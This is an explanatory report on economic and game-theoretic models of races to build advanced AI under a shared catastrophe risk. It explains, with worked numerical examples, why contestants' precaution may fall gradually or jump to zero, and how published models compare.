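# Zero precaution in races that carry a shared risk of catastrophe

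## What does zero precaution mean in a race with a shared catastrophe risk?

In a technology race, several companies or states each try to be first to build something valuable. Some technologies are dangerous when their makers hurry, and sometimes an accident would harm every contestant, including the careful ones. Researchers have modeled such races mathematically, mostly with advanced artificial intelligence in mind, to work out how much care self-interested contestants would take. In some models, every contestant is fully careful while the prize is small and takes no care once the prize passes a threshold. In others, care decreases gradually as the prize grows.

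Formal work on AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which modelled teams that could trade safety for a better chance of building the first AI. Several economists published their own models in 2026, some of which follow the contestants' choices over time.

Suppose three laboratories are trying to build the first AI system that can do nearly any intellectual job. The first to succeed will earn much more than the other two. Each lab could spend an extra month testing its system before release, or move some engineers from making the system more capable to making it controllable, but either step would let a rival gain ground. If any lab's system escaped human control, all three labs would suffer.

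Published models fill in this outline differently. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people across a wide range of mental tasks. In Tan's (2025) *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, safety testing takes time, and a failed system ruins both the winner and the loser. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The contestants can also be states. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyzes great powers competing over risky technologies and lists a crisis that escalates by accident among the shared dangers.

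A catastrophe would harm every contestant, so one that rushes bears only part of the expected harm it causes. Suppose a catastrophe would do 300 units of harm to each of the three labs. A lab that rushes and adds one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe raises its own expected harm by 3 units and its two rivals' combined expected harm by 6. A purely self-interested lab ignores the 6. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls this the hazard externality. An externality is a harm that one party's decision imposes on others.

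### Terms and symbols

Precaution, written *s*, is the share of a contestant's effort, from 0 to 1, that goes to safety work that slows it down. A lab that gives a fifth of its effort to tests that delay its release has *s* = 0.2. Speed, written *x*, is the remaining share, so *x* = 1 − *s*, or 0.8 for that lab. Because *s* is a share, it can fall while the amount of safety work rises. A lab that doubles its budget and cuts *s* from 0.2 to 0.15 spends 50% more on safety work than before.

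At full precaution (*s* = 1), speed is zero. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this means development pauses. In other models, it makes more sense to read zero speed as the slowest and safest pace, since a fully careful team in the 2013 model can still win if it is capable enough.

The prize, *B*, is how much more the winner gains than the loser when there is no catastrophe. If a lab would get 50 from winning and 10 from losing, because it can still use the winner's invention, then *B* is 40. The shared loss, *D*, is what each contestant loses in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. In the three-lab example, *D* is 300. The worst-case risk, *q*, is the probability of catastrophe when every contestant takes zero precaution. If *q* = 0.2, such a race ends in catastrophe one time in five. How the probability rises towards *q* as the contestants speed up is a separate assumption, which strongly affects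 the results.

A contest success function is the formula that turns the contestants' speeds into their chances of winning. If chances are proportional to speeds, a lab at speed 0.8 beats a lab at speed 0.4 two times out of three. Under a linear formula, each equal step in a contestant's lead adds the same amount to its chance of winning. The speed advantage, *a*, measures how large that addition is. It is close to zero where luck decides the race, and larger where a contestant delayed by a few weeks would probably lose.

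A contestant's best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. The expected payoff is the average payoff over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who each have a different favourite coffee shop but care more about sitting together. If your friend is at the shop you like less, your best response is to go there too.

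An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no contestant gains by changing its own choice alone. The coffee-shop example has two equilibria, one at each shop, because once both friends are at the same shop, neither wants to leave. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, for example, Dziuda says firms may keep racing even when reaching AGI is worth less than nothing to them on average. A catastrophe would hurt a firm just as much if it had dropped out, so the firm may as well stay in and hope to win.

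The joint optimum is the set of choices that maximises the contestants' combined payoff. If somebody is sure to collect the prize and waiting does not reduce its value, speed only adds danger, so the joint optimum is for every contestant to take full precaution. If waiting lowers the combined payoff, the joint optimum allows some speed. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period" that starts with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, whereas the common rule that is best for the three together would stretch it to 69 months. Gan took the 18-month figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and used the model to calculate the 69-month figure. Neither number is a forecast, and the common rule is not necessarily best for society, because Gan's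 calculation leaves out customers and everyone else outside the labs.

Competition can make contestants go slower than the joint optimum as well as faster. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may rush to deploy AI, but may also wait too long because each hopes to learn from the other's experiments.

### Corner and interior solutions

The economics textbook figure *Figure 4.20 A Corner Solution*, from Macmillan, describes a shopper named Greg who can spend his money on mystery novels and Bluetooth speakers. Given his tastes, his income and the prices, Greg does best with two speakers and no novels. Economists call this a corner solution because his best choice is at the end of the allowed range, since he can't buy fewer than zero novels. If he did best buying some of both, his choice would be an interior solution.

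For a contestant in a race, the corners are *s* = 0, no precaution, and *s* = 1, full precaution. Going slightly faster raises both the chance of winning *B* and the chance of losing *D*. If the expected gain from extra speed exceeds the expected loss at every level of precaution, the contestant does best at *s* = 0, and if the loss exceeds the gain at every level, it does best at *s* = 1. An interior solution requires a speed at which the two are equal, with the gain larger than the loss at lower speeds and smaller at higher speeds.

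A contestant at *s* = 0 may therefore still dread a catastrophe. It takes no precaution only because, at each step down from full precaution, the better odds of winning mattered slightly more to it than the added danger.

### Ending at zero and getting there in a jump

The claim that precaution ends at zero is easy to confuse with the separate claim that it jumps there. A jump means that the best level of precaution changes by a large amount when something such as the prize moves slightly past a threshold.

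We can't tell from Greg's empty bookshelf how it came to be empty. He might have reached this corner gradually, going from five novels to three to one to none as they became more expensive. A driver who regards the petrol at two neighbouring stations as identical also ends at a corner, but gets there in one jump. The driver buys all of it at the cheaper station, so a price change of a penny can move all those purchases across the road.

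The table gives invented figures for the best level of precaution as the prize grows, with one row for each combination of the two claims.

| Pattern | *B* = 10 | *B* = 20 | *B* = 30 | *B* = 40 | *B* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual cut that ends at zero | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Jump to zero | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jump that stops short of zero | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gradual cut that stops short of zero | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

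The last column alone does not show whether precaution fell to zero gradually or in a jump. Even the whole second row leaves some doubt, since precaution might have fallen steeply but smoothly somewhere between prizes of 20 and 30.

Published models of AI races show that a sudden drop in precaution is different from a drop to zero. In one version of the 2013 model, precaution is proportional to how much differences in the teams' capability matter, so it falls gradually and reaches zero only when capability does not matter at all. Roussel and colleagues let each state choose between a complete pause, with a safety level of 1, and racing, with a safety level of 0.85, which they pair with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state in their model that switches from pausing to racing drops abruptly from 1 to 0.85, which is still far from zero.

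Contestants can also change course abruptly without a jump in this sense. The two friends might switch from one coffee shop to the other, though neither shop had changed, just because each came to expect that their friend would go there. Roussel and colleagues find conditions under which a race has the same structure, with one equilibrium in which both states pause and another in which both race. A loss of trust could then make the states switch from pausing to racing even if the prize and the danger stayed the same.

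### What a contestant at zero still does

Zero precaution means that a contestant does no safety work that would slow it down. It may still do safety work that doesn't slow it down, and there is a fair amount of such work in AI development.

AI researchers use the terms "alignment tax" and "safety tax" for what a developer gives up to make a system safe. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the tax into lost performance, money spent on development, and the time needed to make a trained model fit for release. The delay is the clearest form of precaution, but money and performance also count toward *s* whenever they would otherwise have helped the lab get ahead. The tax on a given piece of work can change. When OpenAI first trained GPT-3, an early language model, to follow instructions, the process took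 about nine months. Once the company had the infrastructure, it could produce a fairly good model in three.

Sometimes the tax is negative, meaning that safety work makes the product better. According to the same essay, most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that resulted from this training, to a model of similar size without it. *The case for a negative alignment tax* describes an extreme case in which a technique removes the danger and improves capabilities so much that no developer could compete without it. A lab at *s* = 0 would adopt such a technique at once because it would make the lab faster.

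More recent examples are less dramatic. *Positive Alignment* (2026) reports that models went from rejecting almost no harmful requests to rejecting more than 97% of them, and that such advances made it possible to offer increasingly capable systems to the public. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) presents a method that adds synthetic text to the data developers would train a model on anyway, with only a marginal effect on the model's general abilities. Customers, courts and regulators also give companies reasons to make their products safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that companies that release unsafe products risk lawsuits and burdensome rules, although market forces alone may not produce enough safety. If a lawsuit would set a firm back in the race, the testing that prevents it may not slow the firm overall.

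Gan's model explicitly assumes that half of the usual growth in safety knowledge needs no computing power of its own, so a lab that gave none to safety research would still gain safety knowledge at half the normal rate.

The worst-case risk *q* is therefore the danger that remains when a technology's makers do all the safety work that doesn't slow them down and nothing more, rather than the danger if they ignored safety. Better safety methods that don't slow them down would lower *q* while *s* stayed at zero. So a large safety department is weak evidence that a company takes precaution, unless some of the department's work delays a release or uses resources that would otherwise have sped the company up.

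With these definitions, the disagreement among the models comes down to one question: which assumptions make a model predict a jump to zero?

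## Why does the simplest model jump from full to zero precaution?

The jump appears in a very simple race, where each step of precaution lowers the chance of winning by the same amount and reduces the danger by the same amount. The linear example below was invented for this report, though its parts are standard.

### The linear example

Two contestants choose their levels of precaution, *s*₁ and *s*₂, at the same time. If they choose the same level, each wins with probability 1/2. If they choose differently, the faster one has an edge proportional to its lead. For contestant 1,

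chance of winning = 1/2 + (*a*/2)(*s*₂ − *s*₁),

and contestant 2 has whatever chance is left. With a speed advantage of *a* = 0.5, a contestant that takes no precaution beats a fully careful rival three times out of four.

Economists have used this kind of formula for other contests. *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests* (Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya, 2016) traces one version to Che and Gale, who cut it off at 0 and 1 because a chance can't go beyond those limits. Here no cut-off is needed as long as *a* is at most 1. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) explains that the straight line corresponds to uniformly distributed luck, meaning that a lucky break of any size within a fixed range is as likely as any other. At *a* = 0.5, luck can favour either contestant by up to twice the largest possible lead in speed. Each small addition to a lead then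 overcomes as many unlucky breaks as the last one did.

The danger is a straight line too:

probability of catastrophe = *q*(1 − (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2).

The risk of catastrophe is *q* if neither contestant takes any precaution, half of *q* if one takes full precaution and the other takes none, and zero if both take full precaution. The result could change if the risk rose nonlinearly as precaution fell.

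Each contestant's payoff is its expected prize minus its expected loss:

payoff = *B* × chance of winning − *D* × probability of catastrophe.

The winner in this model keeps the prize even if there is a catastrophe, whereas in the 2013 model, according to the summary in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), the winner enjoys the prize only if it avoids disaster.

Now suppose contestant 1 goes from no precaution to full precaution. Its chance of winning falls by *a*/2, which costs it *aB*/2. The probability of catastrophe falls by *q*/2, which saves it *qD*/2. So one unit of precaution changes its payoff by

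−*aB*/2 + *qD*/2,

and a tenth of a unit changes it by a tenth as much. Neither *s*₁ nor *s*₂ appears in this expression. The next step of precaution is worth the same to a careful contestant as to a reckless one, and it doesn't matter what the rival is doing.

If *aB* is less than *qD*, each increase in precaution makes the contestant better off, so it should choose full precaution (*s* = 1). If *aB* is greater than *qD*, each increase makes it worse off, so it should choose none (*s* = 0). When the two are equal, all levels are equally good. The threshold prize is therefore *B* = *qD*/*a*.

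A dominant strategy is a choice that is best whatever the others do. In a paper with Vaidya, Skaperdas and Toukan find such strategies in contests where, as here, each side's effort changes the chance of winning by an amount that doesn't depend on the other's effort. In those contests, it doesn't matter whether the two sides move together or in turn. The same is true of the linear example, so distrust plays no part in it. Above the threshold, a contestant would race even if it knew its rival was being careful, and one contestant's public promise to go slowly would not slow the other.

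### A prize of 39 and a prize of 41

Let *a* = 0.5, *q* = 0.2 and *D* = 100. The threshold is then 0.2 × 100 / 0.5 = 40. The table gives one contestant's expected payoff at three levels of precaution when its rival is fully careful.

| Prize | No precaution | Half precaution | Full precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B* = 39 | 19.25 | 19.375 | 19.5 |
| *B* = 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| *B* = 41 | 20.75 | 20.625 | 20.5 |

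If the rival took no precaution, every number would be about 20 lower, but the differences within each row would be the same.

At a prize of 39, both contestants take full precaution, so there is no risk and each expects half the prize, or 19.5. At a prize of 41, neither takes any precaution. The probability of catastrophe is then 20%, and each expects to gain 20.5 from the prize and lose 20 from the danger, for a net of 0.5. If both had taken full precaution, each would have expected 20.5.

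So a slightly larger prize leaves both contestants much worse off. The prize would have to reach 79 before their expected payoff from racing matched what they expected from being careful at 39. But at 41, a contestant gains only 0.25 by dropping all its precaution, so a slight distaste for endangering others would keep it at *s* = 1, as long as that distaste was worth more than 0.25 to it. At a prize of 60, the gain would be 5.

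At exactly 40, a contestant's payoff is 20 times its rival's precaution and doesn't depend on its own precaution. Any pair of choices is therefore an equilibrium, including full precaution by both, where each gets 20, and no precaution by either, where each gets nothing.

### Why the best choice is never in the middle

In the simplest model, the payoff rises or falls in a straight line as precaution increases from zero to full, so it is highest at one end. If the slope changes from slightly upward to slightly downward, the best choice jumps from full precaution to zero without passing through the levels between.

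Suppose that at a prize of 41 a contestant has cut its precaution from 1 to 0.5 because each step improved its payoff. Cutting from 0.5 to 0.4 improves its payoff by exactly as much as cutting from 0.6 to 0.5 did, and the same is true of each later step of that size, so the contestant has just as much reason to continue to zero.

This is a general fact about linear objectives, well known to engineers from optimal control, the mathematics of choosing a setting over time. The setting, such as a drug dose or a harvest rate, has to stay between two limits. The rule for a linear objective in *Lecture Note for Bounded Controls in Continuous-Time and Control of Several Variables* (Wang, 2026) is to choose the upper limit when the slope is positive and the lower limit when it is negative. Solutions that switch between the limits this way are called "bang-bang". When the slope is zero, the rule doesn't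 determine the setting, and the formula in Liberzon's textbook *Calculus of Variations and Optimal Control* has a question mark for that case.

In those problems the slope usually changes sign as time passes, whereas in the linear example it changes sign as the prize grows. The reasoning at any moment is the same.

Wang also considers an objective with a penalty proportional to the square of the setting. The slope then changes with the setting itself, so the best setting can be between the limits. In a worked example with limits of 0 and 2, the best setting stays at 2 for a while, then declines smoothly instead of jumping, and reaches 0 at the end.

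### Why the shared loss does not prevent the jump

The contestants drop their precaution even though both know they would each lose 100 in a catastrophe. The next table shows what happens when the prize is 41 and contestant 1 drops all its precaution.

| Change in | Contestant 1 | Contestant 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected prize | +10.25 | −10.25 | 0 |
| Expected loss from catastrophe | −10 | −10 | −20 |
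| Payoff | +0.25 | −20.25 | −20 |

The 10 that contestant 1 ignores is again the hazard externality. The prize money that makes dropping precaution worthwhile comes entirely from its rival, an effect Gan calls business stealing. Contestant 2 has the same choice and the same reasons, so each gains 0.25 from its own decision and loses 20.25 from the other's.

For the pair, the gains and losses of prize money cancel out, and their combined payoff is

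*B* − *qD*(2 − *s*₁ − *s*₂).

Each unit of precaution adds *qD*, or 20, to this total, so the joint optimum is full precaution regardless of the size of the prize *B*.

If each contestant cared about its rival's loss in a catastrophe as much as its own, the threshold would double from 40 to 80, but precaution would still jump from full to zero. If instead speed had no effect on who won (*a* = 0), there would be no threshold, and both contestants would take full precaution however large the prize. At a prize of 41, either change would restore full precaution, but at 100 only the second would.

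Gan separates the same two forces in his model of three labs. He measures danger by cumulative hazard, a running total. While the total is small, adding 0.01 to it raises the probability of catastrophe by about one percentage point. Under a common rule, the labs would accept another month of delay if it lowered the total by at least 0.0025. A racing lab would require a reduction of at least 0.083. Of that, 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize, only 0.005 from ignoring the harm to rivals, and the rest from ordinary impatience.

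I would not read much into the exact split, since Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. His estimate of the contest's share of the extra catastrophe probability also depends on the order of the calculation, and is about 91% if he removes the contest first but about 39% if he first makes each lab count all the danger it adds.

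The linear example closely resembles the public goods game in economics, in which each player can pay for something that benefits everyone. In the version in CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, farmers decide whether to contribute to an irrigation project, and a farmer makes more money by not contributing, whatever the others do. In *Charitable Giving in the Laboratory*, Menietti, Recalde and Vesterlund describe an experiment in which four people have $8 each. The experimenters double every dollar put into a group account and split it equally among the four, so a contributor gets back 50 cents of each dollar. A selfish player does best by giving nothing, while the group does best if everyone gives everything. These choices are at opposite ends of the range because every dollar brings the same return. If each dollar returned slightly more than a dollar to the person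 giving it, the selfish choice would jump from nothing to everything.

Precaution is a contribution of this kind. When the prize is 41, a contestant that takes full precaution gives up 10.25 of its expected prize and gains 10 in safety. The one difference from the laboratory game is that the 10.25 goes to the rival instead of being spent. The rival also gains 10 in safety.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many of AI's potential harms would fall on third parties. Counting harm to outsiders in the linear example would not change the joint optimum, which is already full precaution, but it would increase the total expected harm from racing.

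### When does the prize outweigh the expected damage?

In the example, contestants race when the *extra* prize money they expect from going faster exceeds the *extra* damage they expect to suffer themselves. Comparing the total prize with the total expected damage can wrongly predict either racing or precaution.

In a race decided mostly by luck, with *a* = 0.1 and a prize of 150, both contestants take full precaution, even though each would expect 75 from the prize and only 20 in damage if both raced without precaution. Dropping precaution would raise a contestant's chance of winning by only five percentage points, which is worth 7.5, and would add 10 to its expected damage. With so small a speed advantage, the threshold is 200.

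When speed matters as much as the formula allows (*a* = 1) and the prize is 21, two contestants that both race each expect 10.5 from the prize and 20 in damage, a net loss of 9.5. They race anyway because the prize exceeds the threshold of 20. A contestant that switched to full precaution alone would be certain to lose the race and would still face a 10% chance of catastrophe from its rival, for an expected loss of 10. Dziuda describes much the same predicament, remarking that firms may keep racing for something worth less than nothing to them on average.

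Danger that a contestant can't affect doesn't change its choice between full and zero precaution. In the example with *a* = 0.5, suppose there is also a 30% chance of catastrophe that neither contestant's precaution can reduce, on top of the danger from the race. Each contestant expects to lose another 30 whatever it does, so the threshold is still 40. At a prize of 41, both would take no precaution, with a 50% chance of catastrophe and an expected loss of 29.5 each.

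## Which models contain the jump because they allow only two choices?

In the linear example, contestants could choose any level of precaution but chose either the lowest or the highest because every step was worth the same. Many published models allow only two choices, such as "safe" and "unsafe" or "deploy" and "wait". Contestants in these models can't reduce precaution slightly, so any change is abrupt, whatever the modeller assumes about the danger or the contest.

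For the contestant in the earlier table, the best level of precaution falls in equal steps from 1 at a prize of 10 to 0 at a prize of 50. If its payoff falls off equally fast on either side of the best level and it can choose only 0 or 1, it picks whichever is nearer to the best level. It therefore takes full precaution at prizes of 10 and 20 and none at 40 and 50, so the gradual decline becomes a jump at 30.

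A two-choice model can still show when contestants prefer one option to the other, and who bears the consequences. The four models below differ considerably on both points.

### When one racer endangers everyone

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline path to AGI and an accelerated path that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country gets there first. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one accelerates, it is more likely to win. If either country accelerates, both suffer a fixed loss, even if the cautious one wins. The loss is no larger if both accelerate.

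To compare this with the linear example, suppose an accelerating country beats a baseline one three times out of four and the shared cost is 20. The table gives one country's expected payoff, where coming second without a catastrophe counts as zero.

| Prize and choice | Rival on baseline path | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| *B* = 40, baseline | 20 | −10 |
| *B* = 40, accelerated | 10 | 0 |
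| *B* = 100, baseline | 50 | 5 |
| *B* = 100, accelerated | 55 | 30 |

At a prize of 100, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 30 each, though they would have got 50 each if both had stayed cautious. At a prize of 40, a country with a cautious rival does better by staying cautious too. In general, both countries staying cautious is an equilibrium if the prize, multiplied by the extra chance of winning that a country gets from accelerating alone, is less than the shared cost. Here that means 0.25 × *B* < 20, or a prize below 80.

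But acceleration by both countries is also an equilibrium at a prize of 40, and at any other prize. Once one country accelerates, both face the same danger whatever the other does, so the other would only make itself more likely to lose by holding back. In the linear example, a contestant's own precaution always reduced the danger, so below the threshold it was careful even if it expected its rival to race. Trust matters in the RAND model because a second accelerating country adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one, which would change the game.

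They also don't say how much precaution remains on the accelerated path, so it needn't be anywhere near *s* = 0.

### When only the risk-taker loses

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides a race into rounds. In each round, a developer plays safe or unsafe. Playing safe is slower and slightly lowers a developer's payoff. The first developer to finish all the work wins the prize, and developers that finish together split it. Developers also receive small benefits each round, but one caught playing unsafe loses that round's benefits.

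A disaster wipes out everything the unsafe developer has earned but does not affect a safe rival. The probability of disaster is *p* for a developer that is always unsafe and half of *p* for one that is unsafe half the time.

When the end of the race is near, the prize swamps everything else. In the main example it is worth 10,000 over 100 rounds, or 100 a round, against a benefit of 4 and a safety cost of 1. If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, and we leave out the small amounts, the average payoffs per round are:

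| Strategy | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 50 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | 150(1 − *p*) | 75(1 − *p*) |

The unsafe developer's figures start from 150 because it collects the prize in two-thirds of the time.

When *p* is above 1/3, developers as a group earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe. Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to find out which strategy would spread. Their 100 simulated developers tend to copy others who earn more, rather than work out a best response. This copying favours safe play if it earns more than unsafe play against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That requires *p* to be above 7/9, or about 0.78. If unsafe developers are *v* times as fast as safe ones, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/*v* and 1 − 1/(3*v*).

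Between the thresholds, unsafe play spreads even though everyone would earn more if all were safe. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises to 0.94, because a single unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones. Adding a third strategy, which starts safe and then copies the rival's last move, doesn't change the thresholds in a short race, because a developer using it is already behind by the time it responds.

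The paper's supplement tests a shared disaster, in which the safe rival also loses some or all of its payoff. The thresholds in the short race stay the same. This is a mild test because a safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose. The model has no separate loss like *D*, which would hurt the loser as much as the winner.

In a very long race, where the small benefits matter more than the distant prize, sharing the disaster does make a difference. With the same benefit and cost and no monitoring, the copying strategy is favored over unsafe play once *p* exceeds 0.25 if only the unsafe developer suffers, but *p* must exceed 0.5 if both developers lose everything.

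Partial precaution would fit into this model quite easily, since a developer could be unsafe in some rounds and safe in others. Suppose *p* is 0.75 and the rival is always safe. A developer that is unsafe in two rounds does three rounds' work in them, so it finishes after 99 rounds and wins the whole prize, with a 1.5% risk of disaster. It earns about 99 a round, compared with 50 if it is always safe and 37.5 if it is always unsafe.

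The rival could then win by being unsafe slightly more often, and the first developer could respond in the same way. If both chose their best responses, they would undercut each other until neither took any precaution, even at *p* = 0.9, where the two-choice version favours safety. Allowing more choices therefore removes the threshold here and leaves zero precaution at almost any level of risk, because the smallest lead wins the race for certain.

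### When "racing" means 85% precaution

More choices have a very different effect in the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, where states either pause or race at *s* = 0.85 and luck plays a part. When both states do the same, the stronger one's chance of winning is

1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. This is a logistic curve, which is steep when the states are close and flattens out when one is far ahead. Racing against a state that pauses adds 0.15 to a state's lead.

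A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, so the prize, in the sense used so far, is *W*. Only the winner's precaution affects the danger. If there is a catastrophe, each state loses *C* and the winner doesn't get its prize.

Let *L* be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and let *g* = 0.15/σ. If its rival pauses, the state does best to pause as well when

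*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*g*))*L* − 1.

If its rival races, the state does best to pause when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^*g* − 1)*L* − 1.

For two equal states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, both race if the loss from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory, and both pause if it would be more than about 8.9 times that value. Between these thresholds, either outcome is an equilibrium. Reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9.

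If one state has a 90% chance of winning when both race or both pause, the two states switch from racing to pausing at different values of *C*. The leader will pause even against a racing rival once *C* reaches about 1, while the laggard will keep racing against a paused leader until *C* reaches about 3.7.

Roussel and colleagues' payoff formula covers any level of precaution, so we can use it to see the effect of allowing only two choices. The next table again assumes equal states, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. In the last column, each state can choose any level, and its advantage depends on the difference between the two states' levels.

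| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Equilibrium precaution with two choices | Equilibrium precaution with any level |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 or 0.85 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 or 0.85 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 or 0.85 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.2 |

When states can choose any level of precaution, it falls steadily as catastrophe becomes less harmful, with no jump, and ends up far below 0.85. A hurried state that beats a careful one replaces a safe winner with a risky one, but a state that beats an equally hurried rival doesn't. So the more one state hurries, the less risk the other adds by hurrying too. Precaution still never reaches zero, because a winner that causes a catastrophe loses its prize.

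Free choice also raises the threshold for a moratorium. A complete pause by both states is an equilibrium only when *C* is at least 4, compared with 1.6 when there are only two choices. When *C* is 2 or 3, each state would gain by being slightly less careful than a rival that had paused completely, an option the two-choice version doesn't allow. But when *C* is 5, the trust problem disappears, because two states at 0.85 would each prefer to be slightly more careful than the other and would work their way back to a full pause. Roussel and colleagues attribute the trust problem partly to their use of discrete choices, which they consider more realistic.

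### Deploying early, with a middle option

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, give some contestants a third option. Two states gradually learn about a technology, moving from knowledge level 1 to level 3. At level 3, the technology is safe and certain to work. A state at level 1 can only wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. A state at level 2 can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

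The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is enmity, a number between 0 and 1. Both states lose 1 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

Suppose both states are at level 2. If they wait until the technology is safe, each has an even chance of losing the race, so its expected loss is *e*/2, where *e* is enmity. Suppose also that deploying the weaker version now has a 10% chance of ending the race, including a 1% chance of disaster. A state that deploys it has a 10% chance of escaping the expected loss of *e*/2 and a 1% chance of losing 1. Deploying is better than waiting if 0.1 × *e*/2 is more than 0.01, so the states switch from waiting to deploying when enmity passes 0.2.

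A laggard needs a stronger reason to deploy, because the same capability is more dangerous when the state using it understands it less. It deploys when its enmity, multiplied by the chance that its version ends the race, exceeds a higher threshold than the leader's. A laggard whose technology hardly works therefore waits even if it hates its rival, but a capable one may deploy despite the danger.

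Narrowing the capability gap can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous. When enmity is high and the laggard is capable, catching up makes the race safer because the laggard can deploy something equally powerful at less risk. When enmity is moderate, catching up makes the race more dangerous because a laggard that would have waited now deploys. These results hold only for certain ranges of the other parameters, and where the model has several equilibria, the paper uses the one with the least risk of disaster.

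The states' behaviour still changes abruptly, but in several steps. In an example with enmity of 0.3, a state deploys its most powerful version whether it is ahead, behind or level, if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader deploys the weaker version, but states that are level both deploy the most powerful one. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and states that are level deploy the weaker version. Safety research that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

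One extra option is enough for states to choose something between waiting and full deployment. The discrete knowledge levels are also a simplification, as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe point out. They suggest that real laggards may become more cautious as the gap shrinks, without having to catch up.

### Are real decisions all-or-nothing?

Some real choices have only two options. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* begins with hockey players who went without helmets, partly because many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. A player either wears a helmet or doesn't. The first nuclear test, in 1945, was similar. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, physicists had worried since 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans, and they couldn't find out by setting off the bomb partially.

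The physicists could, however, decide how long to keep checking their calculations before the test. An AI company about to release a system is in a similar position. On any day it either releases the system or doesn't, but it also chooses how many weeks to spend on testing and how bad a result would have to be to stop the release. If it used to accept an estimated 1% risk of serious harm and now accepts 2%, it has cut its precaution gradually, even though every release was a yes-or-no decision. Tan's model has a sliding standard like this, because firms that can only deploy or wait still choose when to deploy.

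Roussel and colleagues defend allowing only two options by arguing that governments make coarse decisions. That describes announcing a moratorium fairly well but is less convincing for keeping one, because a state can interpret the rules loosely or secretly continue some of the forbidden research. Roussel and colleagues expect that a third option, continuing development with more attention to safety, would be best under specific conditions.

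Two choices are a reasonable simplification when the yes-or-no act itself creates most of the danger and contestants have little control over how carefully they prepare for it. Otherwise, a modeller who wants to claim that precaution collapses needs to include intermediate levels of precaution and show that contestants don't choose them.

### Does a mix of safe and unsafe developers count as a gradual cut?

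Even if each developer is either safe or unsafe, the share of unsafe developers could change gradually. An earlier version of the evolutionary model, in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), seems to show this. Always-unsafe play has a share of 81% when the probability of disaster is 0.75, and 0% when it is 0.9.

The 81% in the first case is a share of time, not of developers. The calculation assumes that developers try new strategies so rarely that one strategy takes over the whole population before another appears. All 100 developers are therefore unsafe about four-fifths of the time, and none of them are always unsafe the rest of the time. The share changes smoothly with the risk because developers sometimes copy a rival that earns less than they do. If they copied only higher earners, the change would be sharper.

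*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates the same race on networks, where developers compete only with their neighbours. A square grid makes little difference, but unsafe play becomes much less common under almost all conditions when a few developers have many rivals and most have few. The average amount of precaution can therefore vary with the pattern of competition, although no developer is ever partly careful.

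A single developer can also mix safe and unsafe choices over time if it responds to its rival. In the theoretical benchmark for a race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the most common strategy at a maximum risk of 10% is to always play unsafe. At 60%, it is to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90%, it is to start safe and then copy the rival.

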